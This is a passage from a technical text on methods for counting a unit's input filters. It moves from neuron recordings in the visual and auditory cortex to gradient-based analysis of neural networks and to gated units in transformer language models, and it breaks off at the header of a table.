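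This happens if both thresholds in the example rise to 2, so that $r = \max(0, x_1 - 2) + \max(0, x_2 - 2)$. An input of length 2.5 along either axis produces a response of 0.5, but an input of the same length along (1, 1) produces none. The average still points along (1, 1), but the best curve along that direction now explains 33% of the variance, while a curve along $x_1$ alone explains 50%.

In *Recurrent Network Dynamics; a Link between Form and Motion* (Joukes, Yu and colleagues, 2017), models with one or more filters failed this test on neurons in V2, the visual area that follows V1. The inputs were black-and-white checkerboards of 16 × 16 squares. One type was random. The other six had correlations among three or four squares at a time but no lower-order correlations, so their average and covariance were the same as those of the random type.

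Joukes and colleagues used averages and covariances to find up to 15 filters for each neuron, gave each filter its own curve, and summed the results. They scored a model by correlating its mean responses to the seven types with the neuron's. For one neuron, a model with five filters scored 0.98 on the checkerboards used for fitting. On new checkerboards, models of that neuron scored only about 0.5, however many filters they had. Noise could not explain the drop, because the neuron's mean responses to two halves of the checkerboards had a correlation of 0.93.

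They then trained a recurrent network, in which units in the same layer also feed into one another over time, to reproduce the responses of 123 V2 neurons. The mean correlation between its outputs and the neurons' responses was 0.88 on the training checkerboards and 0.81 on new ones.

This result is strong evidence against the fitted filter models, but weaker evidence about what a model needs to reproduce the neurons' responses. Joukes and colleagues note that a large enough feedforward network could perform as well as the recurrent one. They trained the recurrent network on the time course of the responses and on all the neurons at once, which probably reduced overfitting. The filter models used only each neuron's mean response, and their fitting method could easily miss filters that matter only through products of three or four squares.

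### Adding a second filter

Adding a second filter never worsens the best fit to the data used for fitting, because the filter can be set to have no effect. An improvement therefore counts only if it carries over to new inputs.

For the two-rectifier unit, adding $v$ raises the explained variance from 85% to 100% if the model allows any joint function of $u$ and $v$. Adding $v$ does not improve a linear regression, because $E[r\,v] = 0$. A sum of one curve in $u$ and another in $v$ explains 97% of the variance, while a sum of one curve in $x_1$ and another in $x_2$ explains all of it. Both pairs of filters span the same plane, so the missing 3% comes from the choice of axes, not from a third filter.

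The covariance method finds the second direction easily, because the driving inputs have a variance of 1.5 along (1, −1). Sharpee explains that with Gaussian inputs, an experimenter can find filters one at a time, each time searching only the directions perpendicular to those already found. This shortcut does not work with natural inputs.

A fair comparison between one filter and several keeps the models as similar as possible in other respects. *Inference of neuronal functional circuitry with spike-triggered non-negative matrix factorization* compares a single-filter model of retinal ganglion cells with a model that rectifies the outputs of several smaller filters before adding them. Both models give each pixel about the same total weight, so a difference in their predictions mainly reflects the rectification.

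The number of filters that improves predictions also depends on the amount of data. In *Inference of nonlinear receptive field subunits with spike-triggered clustering*, four to six filters typically gave the best predictions for macaque OFF parasol cells, which are ganglion cells that respond to darkening. These models were fitted on 24 minutes of coarse noise and tested on 3 minutes. With finer pixels, even 97 minutes of data were not enough for the basic method. When it fitted five filters, one resembled the whole receptive field and the others were mostly noise. An experimenter with only the fine-pixel data might have concluded that each cell had one filter.

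With enough data, nearly every unit benefits a little from a second filter. In *Adaptation to Changes in Higher-Order Stimulus Statistics in the Salamander Retina*, Tkačik, Ghosh and colleagues (2014) recorded from ganglion cells while the whole screen flickered. A second filter improved predictions for essentially all cells, though sometimes only slightly. The researchers therefore accepted one filter as sufficient if it captured more than 90% of the information per spike that two filters captured. Of the 15 cells that fired often enough for a reliable comparison, eight met this standard. One filter approximates these cells well, but they may have more than one.

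### Holding the filter output fixed

For an artificial unit, one pair of inputs with equal filter outputs but different responses is enough to refute a proposed filter $w$. A researcher can construct pairs with equal filter outputs by taking an input and adding a pattern perpendicular to $w$.

The two-rectifier unit fails this test by a wide margin. At the input $(t, -t)$ the apparent filter's output is zero for every $t$, so the fitted model predicts a constant response of 0.56. The true response is $|t|$, which grows without limit. White noise seldom contains inputs far along this line (only about 3 in 1,000 have $|v| > 3$), so the largest errors have little effect on the average score.

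The starting point and step size both matter. At (3, 3), moving along (1, −1) doesn't change the unit's response until one coordinate becomes negative, because the increase in one coordinate cancels the decrease in the other. A researcher who tried only small steps around this input would conclude that one filter fully explains the unit's response.

The direction matters too. If the same unit receives 32 × 32 colour images and ignores all but two of the 3,072 entries, a random perpendicular step of length 10 typically changes $v$ by only about 0.18. Better options are to use a direction suggested by the covariance or to search for the perpendicular change that alters the response most.

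An error in the estimated filter can also make the response change. If the estimate is 5.5° from the true filter, as is typical for a rectified unit with 48 entries and 10,000 samples, a step of length 10 perpendicular to the estimate can change the true filter's output by 0.96. If the curve is increasing and a step raises the response because of this error, the opposite step lowers it or, where the curve is flat, leaves it unchanged. In the two-rectifier unit, steps from zero along (1, −1) and (−1, 1) both raise the response, so no small correction to the filter could make an increasing single-filter model fit.

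Physiologists have long used versions of this test. *Applying Super-Resolution and Tomography Concepts to Identify Receptive Field Subunits* notes that many retinal ganglion cells respond strongly to patterns of light and dark that leave the average illumination of the receptive field unchanged. A single-filter model that only adds up the light in the receptive field cannot reproduce these responses.

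The clustering study used a more exact version of this test. The experimenters estimated each cell's linear receptive field and then showed the cell *null stimuli*, patterns whose dot product with that receptive field was zero. An experimenter can make a null stimulus from any input $x$ by subtracting the component of $x$ along the filter, which leaves $x - (w \cdot x)\,w$ for a filter $w$ of length 1. A single-filter cell should respond to every null stimulus as it does to a blank screen, but the macaque cells did not. OFF parasol cells responded more strongly than ON parasol cells, which respond to brightening, and a model with several subunits explained the responses far better than a linear receptive field.

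### Changing the distribution of inputs

If a unit has one filter and one static curve, both stay the same whichever inputs the experimenter presents. An experimenter can test this model by estimating the filter and the curve on two sets of inputs, using a method that is valid for both sets. A change in either the filter or the curve is evidence against the model.

Changing only the contrast or correlations of zero-mean Gaussian noise is a poor test of whether one filter is enough. Each rectifier in the example is still active half of the time, so the mean gradient stays at (0.5, 0.5) and the corrected average still points along (1, 1). By contrast, moving the mean of white noise with variance 1 from zero to (1, −1) changes the mean gradient to (0.84, 0.16) and rotates the estimated filter by 34°.

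Checking only the filter can miss a change in the curve. Doubling the standard deviation of the noise leaves the filter unchanged but doubles the mean response at $u = 0$ from 0.56 to 1.13, because $v$ varies more widely.

Tkačik and colleagues compared filters across nine distributions of light intensity with the same mean. Two were Gaussian with different contrasts, and four were skewed, meaning that extreme values were more common on one side of the mean. The other three differed in *kurtosis*, which is high when extreme values are common on both sides. The non-Gaussian distributions covered much of the range that the researchers measured in photographs. The spike-triggered average changed shape systematically with the skew, but this change came from its known bias with skewed inputs. Maximally informative dimensions, which avoid that bias, gave very similar filters.

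Some small differences remained. The median ratio of a filter's net area to its total absolute area, a measure of its shape, differed significantly in 16 of 21 pairs of non-Gaussian conditions. For skewed inputs, filters fitted separately to each condition did not capture significantly more information than one pair of filters fitted to all of these inputs. For the three kurtosis conditions, the separate filters captured 4% to 13% more. The largest difference was in the condition with the fewest spikes, where the filters were hardest to estimate.

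An earlier preprint, *Retinal adaptation and invariance to changes in higher-order stimulus statistics* (Tkačik, Ghosh and colleagues, 2012), reports an average agreement between filters of 97% for cells with one filter and 86% for cells with two. Averaged over all cells and conditions, one filter captured 69% of the information per spike and two captured 81%. The preprint describes the cells as "remarkably invariant", whereas the published paper reports marginal changes.

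This test was less demanding than its use of nine distributions makes it seem. Each filter covered 600 milliseconds, or about 18 independent flickers, and a weighted sum of that many values is close to Gaussian even if each value is not. The skewed and high-kurtosis inputs therefore looked much alike after filtering. The whole screen also had the same brightness at any moment, so the experiment could not reveal filters for different parts of the receptive field.

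Contrast had a much larger effect, and it changed the curve. A fixed filter followed by a fixed curve cannot produce this change. In 19 of 23 cells, the curves from low and high contrast matched only after the researchers rescaled the filter output by the ratio of the contrasts, 1.82, and adjusted for the difference in firing rate.

Such a change does not show that the neuron's internal settings have adapted. Hong, Lundstrom and Fairhall (2008), in *Intrinsic gain modulation and adaptive neural coding*, simulated neurons with fixed parameters and still found that their sensitivity to the mean input changed with its variance. They proved that a neuron with one filter allows only one kind of change. Let $R$ be the mean response to Gaussian white noise, $m$ the mean of every input entry, $\sigma^2$ the variance, and $s$ the sum of the weights of a filter of length 1. Then

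$$\frac{\partial R}{\partial \sigma^2} = \frac{1}{2s^2}\,\frac{\partial^2 R}{\partial m^2}$$

More variable input must raise the response where the plot of $R$ against $m$ bends upward, and lower it where the plot bends downward.

Hong and colleagues tested this on the Hodgkin–Huxley model, a standard set of equations for how ion channels produce spikes. With the usual parameters, the model neuron roughly followed the rule. A second version, with less sodium conductance and more potassium conductance, responded only to rapid changes in its input. Its plots mostly bent downward, yet its firing rate kept rising with the variance, so one filter could not describe it. Formulas relating these changes to the spike-triggered average and covariance held for both versions.

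The same equation shows that one filter is not enough for the two-rectifier unit, even when the filter does not change. For noise with mean 0 and variance 1, $\partial^2 R/\partial m^2$ is 0.80 and $s^2$ is 2, so a single filter along (1, 1) would make the response rise by 0.20 per unit of variance, but it rises by 0.40. Changing $m$ moves the inputs only along (1, 1), whereas raising the variance also spreads them along (1, −1), where the response curves upward as well.

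The parameters of a trained network with frozen weights cannot adapt, so if the estimates are accurate, a change in the estimated filter or curve means the response depends on more than one filter.

### Prediction without mechanism

If a unit passes all four tests, a single filter can predict its responses on the distribution of inputs tested. *Multiplexed computations in retinal ganglion cells of a single type* describes cells that respond almost linearly to a moving bar in the centre of the receptive field, but nonlinearly to one far away. An experimenter who used only central bars would miss the nonlinear responses. Similarly, the two-rectifier unit is linear when its inputs come from a layer of rectified units. Those inputs are never negative, so the response is exactly $x_1 + x_2$, and the unit passes every test that uses inputs the layer can produce.

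Even a model that is exact for every input does not reveal the mechanism. Suppose that a network computes

$$r = \max(0, x_1 + x_2) - \max(0, -x_1 - x_2)$$

Two rectified units together always produce $x_1 + x_2$, a linear function with one filter, but removing either unit changes the response to half of all white-noise inputs. Joukes and colleagues make the same point about their network, whose accuracy shows that recurrent connections are sufficient for the V2 responses but not that they are necessary.

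The tests also don't show that the unit affects anything else in the network. A unit can pass them perfectly even if all its outgoing weights are zero. To find out whether the single-filter model captures what the rest of the network uses, a researcher has to replace the unit's response with that model's prediction and measure the network's output.

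## Local filters from gradients

The averaging, covariance and fitting methods infer filters from inputs and responses. For an artificial unit, a researcher can also compute the gradient of the response at any input. This gradient acts as a local filter, describing how the response changes when the input changes slightly. In a network of rectified units, the local filter describes these changes exactly throughout a region around the input. Comparing the local filters at different inputs shows how many filters the unit has, and the inputs need not be Gaussian.

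### One linear function per region

At any given input, each hidden unit is either on, if its weighted sum is positive, or off. As long as the pattern of on and off units stays the same, the units that are on copy their sums and the others contribute nothing, so the network computes a linear function plus a constant. For a second-layer unit that is itself on, this function is

$$r = \Big(\sum_{j \text{ on}} w_j v_j\Big) \cdot x + c$$

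where $v_j$ is the filter of first-layer unit $j$ and $w_j$ is the weight on its output. The local filter is the weighted sum of the first-layer filters that are on. In a deeper network, a researcher can find it by deleting every unit that is off and multiplying the remaining weight matrices together. Software that computes gradients automatically gives the same vector.

The pattern changes wherever the weighted sum of some hidden unit passes through zero, and these boundaries divide the input space into regions. The two-rectifier unit $r = \max(0, x_1) + \max(0, x_2)$ has four:

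| Region | Response | Local filter |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1 > 0$, $x_2 > 0$ | $x_1 + x_2$ | (1, 1) |
| $x_1 > 0$, $x_2 < 0$ | $x_1$ | (1, 0) |
| $x_1 < 0$, $x_2 > 0$ | $x_2$ | (0, 1) |
| $x_1 < 0$, $x_2 < 0$ | 0 | (0, 0) |

The response is continuous, so the linear functions on either side of a boundary agree there, and the local filter can change only perpendicular to the boundary. If a first-layer unit switches at the boundary, its filter lies along that direction. For example, moving from the first row of the table to the third changes the local filter by (1, 0), the filter of the rectifier that switched off. Differences between neighbouring gradients can therefore reveal individual first-layer filters, whereas covariance identifies only the subspace they span.

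Each region corresponds to a pattern of active units, so a network with $N$ hidden rectifiers has at most $2^N$ regions, as *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) points out. The actual number can be lower. For example, three lines divide a plane into at most seven regions, not eight. According to *Empirical Bounds on Linear Regions of Deep Rectifier Networks* (2018), the number of regions can grow exponentially with depth.

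A network can have many regions even if its local filters are all multiples of one filter. For example, it could approximate a curve $f(w \cdot x)$ with 100 rectifiers that all have the filter $w$ but different thresholds. It would then have 101 regions, each with a local filter that is a multiple of $w$.

### What a set of gradients shows

By the chain rule, every gradient is a weighted sum of the unit's filters, so it lies in the relevant subspace. Conversely, for smooth responses and networks of rectifiers, if every gradient lies in some subspace, moving perpendicular to that subspace never changes the response. Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, list the two properties as equivalent definitions of a function that depends on only a few directions. The number of filters is thus the dimension of the space the gradients span.

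The gradients of a single-filter unit all lie along one line, so two gradients that are not parallel rule out a single filter. The two-rectifier unit has the gradient (1, 0) at the input (1, −1) and (0, 1) at (−1, 1), so these two inputs show that it is not a single-filter unit, without any estimate of the filter. A set of parallel gradients is weaker evidence for a single filter, because the gradient may point in another direction outside the sampled regions.

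### The gradient outer product

With thousands of gradients, a researcher needs a summary of the directions they span. The *gradient outer product* is

$$G = E[\nabla r\, \nabla r^{\mathsf T}]$$

For a direction $u$ of length 1, $u^{\mathsf T} G u$ is the mean squared slope of the response along $u$. Small changes to the input affect the response most, on average, along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. If an eigenvalue is zero, the response has no slope along its eigenvector at any input in the set. Engineers call the space spanned by the leading eigenvectors the *active subspace*. *Active Subspace of Neural Networks* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) contrasts it with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the inputs themselves vary most, whether or not the response depends on them.

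For the two-rectifier unit and Gaussian white noise,

$$G = \frac{1}{4}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues are 0.75 along (1, 1) and 0.25 along (1, −1). Both are positive, so the unit has two filters, though the eigenvectors are again not the filters.

By Stein's identity, the response-weighted average for white noise is the mean gradient, in which opposite gradients cancel. The mean outer product of the gradients, $G$, avoids this cancellation because it squares the slopes before averaging. For the symmetric unit $r = (w \cdot x)^2$, with $w$ of length 1, $G = 4\,ww^{\mathsf T}$, which gives the direction of $w$. The average and covariance methods both fail for a unit with the curve $f(u) = u^3 - 3u$, but $G = 18\,ww^{\mathsf T}$ still gives the direction. For the response $r = x_1x_2x_3$, the mean gradient and mean Hessian are zero, but $G$ has an eigenvalue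 of 1 along each of the three coordinates.

| Method | What it averages | What it needs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response-weighted average | Gradient | Responses to Gaussian noise | Symmetric responses, and all but one direction |
| Response-weighted covariance | Second derivatives | Responses to Gaussian noise | Directions in which curvature is absent or cancels |
| Gradient outer product | Squared slopes | A network to differentiate, and any set of inputs | Jumps, and directions with no slope at the chosen inputs |

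Because computed gradients do not register jumps, the outer product misses all three filters of the unit $r = 1 + \text{sign}(x_1x_2x_3)$.

The mean gradient must not be subtracted before computing $G$. A strictly linear unit has the same gradient at every input, so subtracting the mean would leave only zeros.

Small eigenvalues also limit the error of a simpler model that keeps only the leading eigenvectors and predicts the response as well as possible from the input's components along them. Cui, Zhang and colleagues show that the model's mean squared error is at most a constant times the sum of the discarded eigenvalues. For Gaussian white noise with variance 1, the constant is 1. Discarding (1, −1) for the two-rectifier unit therefore gives a mean squared error of at most 0.25, and the actual error is 0.10.

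They applied this idea to the hidden layers of the image-recognition network VGG-19, using the gradient of its training loss instead of the gradient of a unit's response. In layers with thousands of neurons, only dozens of eigenvectors were needed to reach 95% of the sum of the eigenvalues.

### Local filters for the human auditory cortex

Researchers can't differentiate a neuron directly, but they can fit a network to its responses and differentiate the network. *Estimating and interpreting nonlinear receptive field of sensory neural responses* (Keshishian, Akbari and colleagues, 2020) did this with recordings from five epilepsy patients who had electrodes implanted in the brain and listened to 30 minutes of stories. The response was the strength of high-frequency electrical activity at an electrode, which rises and falls with the firing of nearby neurons. Of the 97 electrodes that responded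 to speech, 50 were in Heschl's gyrus, which includes the primary auditory cortex, and 47 were in the superior temporal gyrus, which is mostly a later stage of processing.

Each input was the last 400 milliseconds of sound, described by the energy in 32 frequency bands at 40 time steps, or 1,280 entries. For every electrode, the researchers fitted a linear model and a convolutional network of rectified units. On new sentences, the network predicted responses better than the linear model at 87 of the 97 electrodes. It explained on average 0.10 more of the repeatable variance, 0.07 more in Heschl's gyrus and 0.13 more in the superior temporal gyrus. It also clearly outperformed a single-filter model with a fitted curve, so passing a linear prediction through a curve does not account for the whole gain.

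The researchers then computed the network's gradient, or local filter, at each moment of the test sentences. The hidden layers had no added constants, so the response equaled the dot product of the local filter and the sound, plus one constant at the output. Averaged over time, the local filters resembled the linear model's filter, though less closely at the more nonlinear sites.

To measure how much the local filters varied, Keshishian and colleagues arranged them as the columns of a matrix and computed its singular values $\sigma_i$. These are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues of the gradient outer product. They defined the *complexity* of a site as

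$$\frac{\sum_i \sigma_i}{\max_i \sigma_i}$$

Complexity is 1 for a single-filter unit and $k$ for a unit whose gradients spread equally over $k$ directions. Mean complexity was 41.0 in Heschl's gyrus and 59.7 in the superior temporal gyrus. Sites with higher complexity gained more from the network (a correlation of 0.66).

The formula gives considerable weight to small singular values, so these numbers are not filter counts. If one singular value is 1 and the other 1,279 are 0.01 each, the complexity is about 14, even though the first direction accounts for 89% of the sum of squares. Small random errors in the fitted network could therefore raise the complexity substantially.

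Keshishian and colleagues distinguished three ways in which the local filter changed:

- **Gain change:** the filter kept its shape but became larger or smaller. The two areas did not differ significantly.
- **Temporal hold:** the filter kept its shape but moved further back in time from one moment to the next, following a sound as it receded into the past. This lasted about 100 milliseconds on average in Heschl's gyrus and 160 in the superior temporal gyrus.
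- **Shape change:** the filter's pattern changed even after the researchers corrected for shifts in time. They measured it with the complexity formula and found means of 38.8 and 46.8.

Only the first kind of change is compatible with a single filter. If the gradient always lies along $w$, its length can depend only on $w \cdot x$. A gain controlled by another part of the sound would change the direction of the gradient as well. For the response $r = (w \cdot x)\,h(s \cdot x)$, the gradient is

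$$\nabla r = h\,w + (w \cdot x)\,h'\,s$$

and the second term points along the controlling filter $s$. Temporal hold also requires several filters, because each shifted copy of a pattern is a different direction in the 1,280-entry input.

The three measures together predicted a site's complexity with a correlation of 0.94. A high correlation is partly expected, because one of the measures, shape change, is itself the complexity after a correction for time shifts. Clustering the shifted filters gave one main cluster at 84.9% of the sites. Most sites therefore seem to have one typical pattern with many small variations around it.

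### Real variation or limited data

In their published comments on Keshishian and colleagues' *eLife* paper, reviewers asked how much of the variation between local filters reflected the brain and how much came from fitting a flexible network to limited data. The training recordings contained only one response to each sound, so a network could also fit fluctuations unrelated to the sound.

In reply, the researchers refitted the networks on smaller amounts of data and estimated that each doubling of the data reduced the unexplained variance by 10.8%. If that trend continued, halving the unexplained variance would take about 67 times as much data, or more than 30 hours of speech. The networks were therefore far from accurate enough for researchers to attribute every difference between local filters to the brain.

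They also trained 20 networks for each site, leaving out a different twentieth of the data each time, and kept a filter weight only if it had the same sign in at least 19 of the 20. Almost all the visible weights passed. But the test is lenient, because any two networks shared about 95% of their training data and could have fitted the same chance fluctuations.

The reviewers also objected to using the networks to compare brain areas, because a larger gain in one area might mean only that its nonlinearity was easier for this network to learn. They suggested that the variance a linear model fails to explain would be a better measure of nonlinearity. Keshishian and colleagues argue in the paper that this variance alone cannot distinguish one type of nonlinearity from another.

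Wingert, Parida and colleagues (2024), in *Convolutional neural network models describe the encoding subspace of local circuits*, gave more direct evidence on the number of filters. They recorded single neurons in the auditory cortex of ferrets, fitted networks to the responses to thousands of short natural sounds, and found the principal components of each neuron's local filters. For most neurons in the primary auditory cortex, 2 to 11 components accounted for 90% of the variation in these filters, with a mean of 7.

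They then fitted a new model to each neuron's recorded responses, using only the sound's projections onto those components. This model predicted new responses nearly as well as the full network, so the discarded directions contributed little to prediction. A model restricted to a weighted sum of the projections did only about as well as a single-filter model. Adding squares and products of the projections improved its predictions, but it still did worse than the full network.

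Many neurons responded symmetrically along some of their components, most often with the highest firing rate at intermediate values. For neurons whose first component had a symmetric response curve, the single-filter model tended to predict less accurately, and the network improved on it more.

### Gradients and first-layer weights

Researchers can compare a trained network's gradient outer product with its weights. Let $W$ be the matrix whose rows are the first-layer filters. The matrix $W^{\mathsf T}W$ describes how strongly the first layer as a whole responds to each input direction. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* that training makes this matrix proportional to the gradient outer product of the network's output. They called this proposal the *neural feature ansatz*. An ansatz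 is an educated guess about the form of a solution.

In four networks trained to recognise attributes in photographs of faces, the correlation between the entries of the two matrices was 0.998 for smiling, 0.993 for a five o'clock shadow, 0.991 for rosy cheeks and 0.970 for a necktie. For networks trained on 121 sets of tabular data, the median correlation was above 0.85. The proposal also covers deeper layers, with gradients taken with respect to each layer's input. In one face network, the correlations for layers 2 to 5 were above 0.78.

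The outer product also showed which parts of an image a network relied on. One network recognised lipstick with 91% accuracy, but its output was most sensitive to pixels around the eyes. Replacing the lips in every test image with those of one person lowered the accuracy by 3.7 percentage points, while replacing the eyes lowered it by 27.2.

Part of the match follows from algebra. If the network's output is $g(Wx)$, its gradient is $W^{\mathsf T}\nabla g$, so

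$$G = W^{\mathsf T} M\, W, \qquad M = E[\nabla g\, \nabla g^{\mathsf T}]$$

In any network, trained or not, $G$ contains only directions that the first layer responds to. The ansatz is the stronger claim that the relative strengths of these directions in $G$ and $W^{\mathsf T}W$ also match. Whether they do depends on $M$. If $M$ is proportional to the identity matrix, $G$ is proportional to $W^{\mathsf T}W$. If $M$ is proportional to $WW^{\mathsf T}$, $G$ is proportional to $(W^{\mathsf T}W)^2$, so the square root of $G$ is proportional to $W^{\mathsf T}W$.

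Tansley and colleagues showed how this power depends on depth. In a network of $L$ linear layers whose neighbouring weight matrices are balanced, meaning that $W_{l+1}^{\mathsf T}W_{l+1} = W_l W_l^{\mathsf T}$, they proved that

$$W_1^{\mathsf T}W_1 = G^{1/L}$$

throughout training by gradient descent with very small steps. If the layers start unbalanced, weight decay, a penalty on large weights, gradually balances them, and the relation holds after enough training. In an experiment with five linear layers, the cosine similarity of the two sides rose from 0.915 before training to 1.000 after it.

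For nonlinear networks, they found a counterexample in the two-rectifier unit, whose first-layer filters are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Its $W^{\mathsf T}W$ is the identity matrix, which is not proportional to any power of $G$ because every power has nonzero entries off the diagonal. Yet the correlation between the entries of $G$ and the identity is exactly 1, because correlation ignores a constant added to every entry. The high correlations that Radhakrishnan and colleagues report are therefore consistent with matrices that are not strictly proportional.

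Adding a third hidden unit with the filter (1, 1) and an outgoing weight of zero restores the proportionality without changing the output. The proportionality therefore depends partly on weights that do not affect the response.

Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, derived a relation that must hold whenever training with weight decay has converged. At that point, the gradient of the penalised loss with respect to $W$ is zero. Multiplying that condition by $W^{\mathsf T}$ and rearranging gives

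$$W^{\mathsf T}W = -\frac{1}{n\lambda}\sum_{i=1}^n (\nabla_h \ell_i)\, h_i^{\mathsf T}$$

where $h_i$ is the layer's input for training example $i$, $\ell_i$ is the loss on that example, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the weight decay. In networks trained on handwritten digits and small photographs, the right-hand side generally matched the weights better than the gradient outer product did. The match was poor for most of training and rose sharply near the end. For one family of simpler models, the researchers showed that both matrices add up the same terms with different weights, and those weights were nearly proportional in a test on modular arithmetic. This would explain why the original proposal often works.

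### Saturation, ripples and the choice of inputs

A unit has zero gradient when it is off, so the gradient at inputs that leave it off provides no information about its filters. A single-filter unit with a threshold of two standard deviations has zero gradient for 97.7% of white-noise inputs. S-shaped activation functions also flatten near their maximum, so the inputs that drive these units hardest add almost nothing to $G$. The gradient at each layer is the product of the weights and the slopes of the activation functions. *From Black-Box to White-Box* (Moon, 2025) illustrates in very small networks how saturation shrinks this product and changes which hidden units appear to matter. When the unit's own threshold is the problem, a simple remedy is to differentiate the weighted sum that enters its activation function, because that sum has a slope even when the unit is off.

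Steep but tiny ripples cause the opposite problem. Tansley and colleagues consider the response

$$r = \frac{1}{n}\cos(n^2 x_1) + x_2$$

With $n = 10$, the ripple along $x_1$ raises or lowers the response by at most 0.1, but its slope reaches 10. If $x_1$ is spread evenly between $-\pi$ and $\pi$, the mean squared slope is 50 along $x_1$ and 1 along $x_2$. The leading eigenvector therefore points along $x_1$, even though $x_2$ determines nearly all of the response. A direction with a small eigenvalue is guaranteed to matter little, but one with a large eigenvalue may matter little too. Averaging the gradient over small random changes to each input reduces this problem. In this example, adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to $x_1$ lowers the ripple's maximum slope from 10 to below 0.001.

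The result also depends on which inputs the researcher averages over. Boix-Adsera and colleagues trained a small network to compute $0.02\,x_1x_2 + x_3x_4$ on data where all but about 1 in 100,000 inputs were (1, 1, 0, 0). At that input, the function's gradient is nonzero only for $x_1$ and $x_2$, so they dominated the gradient outer product $G$. But fitting the rare inputs required much larger weights for $x_3$ and $x_4$. The cosine similarity between $G$ and $W^{\mathsf T}W$ was below 0.068, compared with 0.994 for the relation that holds at convergence. A researcher who looked only at the leading eigenvector of $G$ would have missed $x_3$ and $x_4$, which had the largest weights.

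Gradients can also emphasise changes that never occur in the data. For example, if $r = x_1 + 10(x_2 - x_3)$ and $x_2$ always equals $x_3$ in the data set, the gradient is (1, 10, −10) everywhere, although only $x_1$ affects the response to these inputs. Multiplying each gradient by $C^{1/2}$, the square root of the inputs' covariance matrix, weights each direction according to how much the inputs vary along it, which here removes the contributions of $x_2$ and $x_3$. The original gradient better describes how the response changes for inputs outside the data set, where $x_2$ and $x_3$ may differ.

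## Filters read from the weights of transformer units

In a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, a researcher can read the filters of many units from the weights without running the network. Each filter applies to the unit's direct inputs, which earlier layers compute from the text.

A transformer keeps a running vector for each token, called the *residual stream*, and every layer adds to it. Within a layer, attention moves information between tokens, and the *multilayer perceptron* (MLP) processes each token's vector separately. The MLP rescales the vector to a standard length and passes the rescaled vector $h$ to thousands of hidden units. Each unit turns $h$ into one number, multiplies its own output vector by that number, and adds the result to the residual stream.

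These hidden units are either standard or gated. Researchers also study the latents of a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network trained to rebuild a model's activations from a small number of active latents.

| Unit | Response | Filters |
|---|---|---|
| Standard unit | $\phi(w \cdot h + c)$ | 1 |
| Gated unit | $(a \cdot h)\,\phi(b \cdot h)$ | 2 |
| Sparse-autoencoder latent | $\max(0,\, w \cdot h + c)$ | usually 1 |

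These filter counts hold only when the input is the rescaled vector $h$. If the residual stream $x$ has $d$ entries, $h$ is roughly $\sqrt{d}\,x/|x|$, so $w \cdot h$ depends on the length of $x$ as well as on $w \cdot x$. Every entry of $x$ contributes to its length, so even a standard unit has many filters when the input is $x$.

### Gated units

Many recent language models, including Llama and Gemma, use gated units. The activation function $\phi$ is usually Swish, $\phi(u) = u/(1 + e^{-u})$, or the similar GELU. Both are close to zero for strongly negative $u$ and close to $u$ for strongly positive $u$. As with the gain-controlled response in the previous section, a gated unit's gradient mixes $a$ and $b$ in proportions that change with the input, so the unit has two filters unless $a$ and $b$ are parallel.

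The gate filter $b$ controls whether the unit responds, and the linear filter $a$ supplies the size and sign of the response. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, describe a unit whose gate filter matches contexts where a verb is likely to come next and whose linear filter matches the prediction "review". When a verb is likely, the response is positive if the residual stream points towards "review" and negative if it points away from it. The unit can therefore add its output vector in one context and subtract it in another. The sign also flips when the gate's output is slightly negative, which is possible because Swish dips to about −0.28 before returning to zero.

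Gerstner and Schütze classified the gated units of 12 language models by comparing each unit's two filters with its output vector. They counted two vectors as related if their cosine similarity was above 0.5 or below −0.5. In the early and middle layers, the output vector tended to point along the linear filter, so the unit strengthened the pattern it detected. In the last layers, the output vector tended to point the opposite way, so the unit weakened that pattern.

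In many units the two filters were nearly perpendicular, so geometrically these units are far from having one filter. That alone isn't surprising, since two random vectors with thousands of entries are nearly always close to perpendicular. But when Gerstner and Schütze examined individual units, they often judged that both filters represented the same concept, which they call *double checking*.

### The product of two filters

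Removing the activation function from a gated unit leaves the *bilinear* unit

$$r = (a \cdot h)(b \cdot h)$$

This is a quadratic function of $h$. It equals $h^{\mathsf T} S\, h$, where $S$ is the symmetric matrix

$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(a b^{\mathsf T} + b a^{\mathsf T})$$

If $a$ and $b$ have length 1, multiplying $S$ by their sum and difference gives

$$S(a + b) = \frac{a \cdot b + 1}{2}\,(a + b), \qquad S(a - b) = \frac{a \cdot b - 1}{2}\,(a - b)$$

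The eigenvectors of $S$ therefore point along $a + b$ and $a - b$. For filters of any length, the two eigenvalues are

$$\lambda = \frac{a \cdot b \pm |a|\,|b|}{2}$$

and all the others are zero. Perpendicular filters of length 1 have eigenvalues of +1/2 and −1/2. At an angle of 60° the eigenvalues are 0.75 and −0.25. If $a = b$, they are 1 and 0, and the unit reduces to the square of one filter.

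The same response can be written as a difference of squares:

$$r = \tfrac{1}{4}\big[((a + b) \cdot h)^2 - ((a - b) \cdot h)^2\big]$$

In the terms used for the visual cortex, the unit has one excitatory and one suppressive direction, and neither is one of the filters in the weights. However, a quadratic with one positive and one negative eigenvalue factors into two dot products in only one way, apart from scale and order. A researcher who knew that the unit was bilinear could therefore recover $a$ and $b$ from its responses. The filters of the model complex cell cannot be recovered this way, because it adds two squares.

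The response-weighted average of a bilinear unit is zero because $h$ and $-h$ produce the same response. The covariance method finds both directions. For Gaussian white noise with variance 1, it gives $E[r\,(hh^{\mathsf T} - I)] = 2S$, where $S$ is the matrix computed from the weights. Adding constants makes the response-weighted average nonzero. For $r = (a \cdot h + \alpha)(b \cdot h + \beta)$, the average is $\beta a + \alpha b$.

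A gated unit lies between these cases. If the gate is a rectifier and the filters are perpendicular and have length 1, the average is $0.40\,a$. This would give an experimenter a clean estimate of the linear filter but no sign of the gate. For this unit and others, the table shows how much of the variance in responses to white noise three kinds of model can explain.

| Response | Best straight line | Best quadratic | Best single filter with any curve | Filters |
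|---|---|---|---|---|
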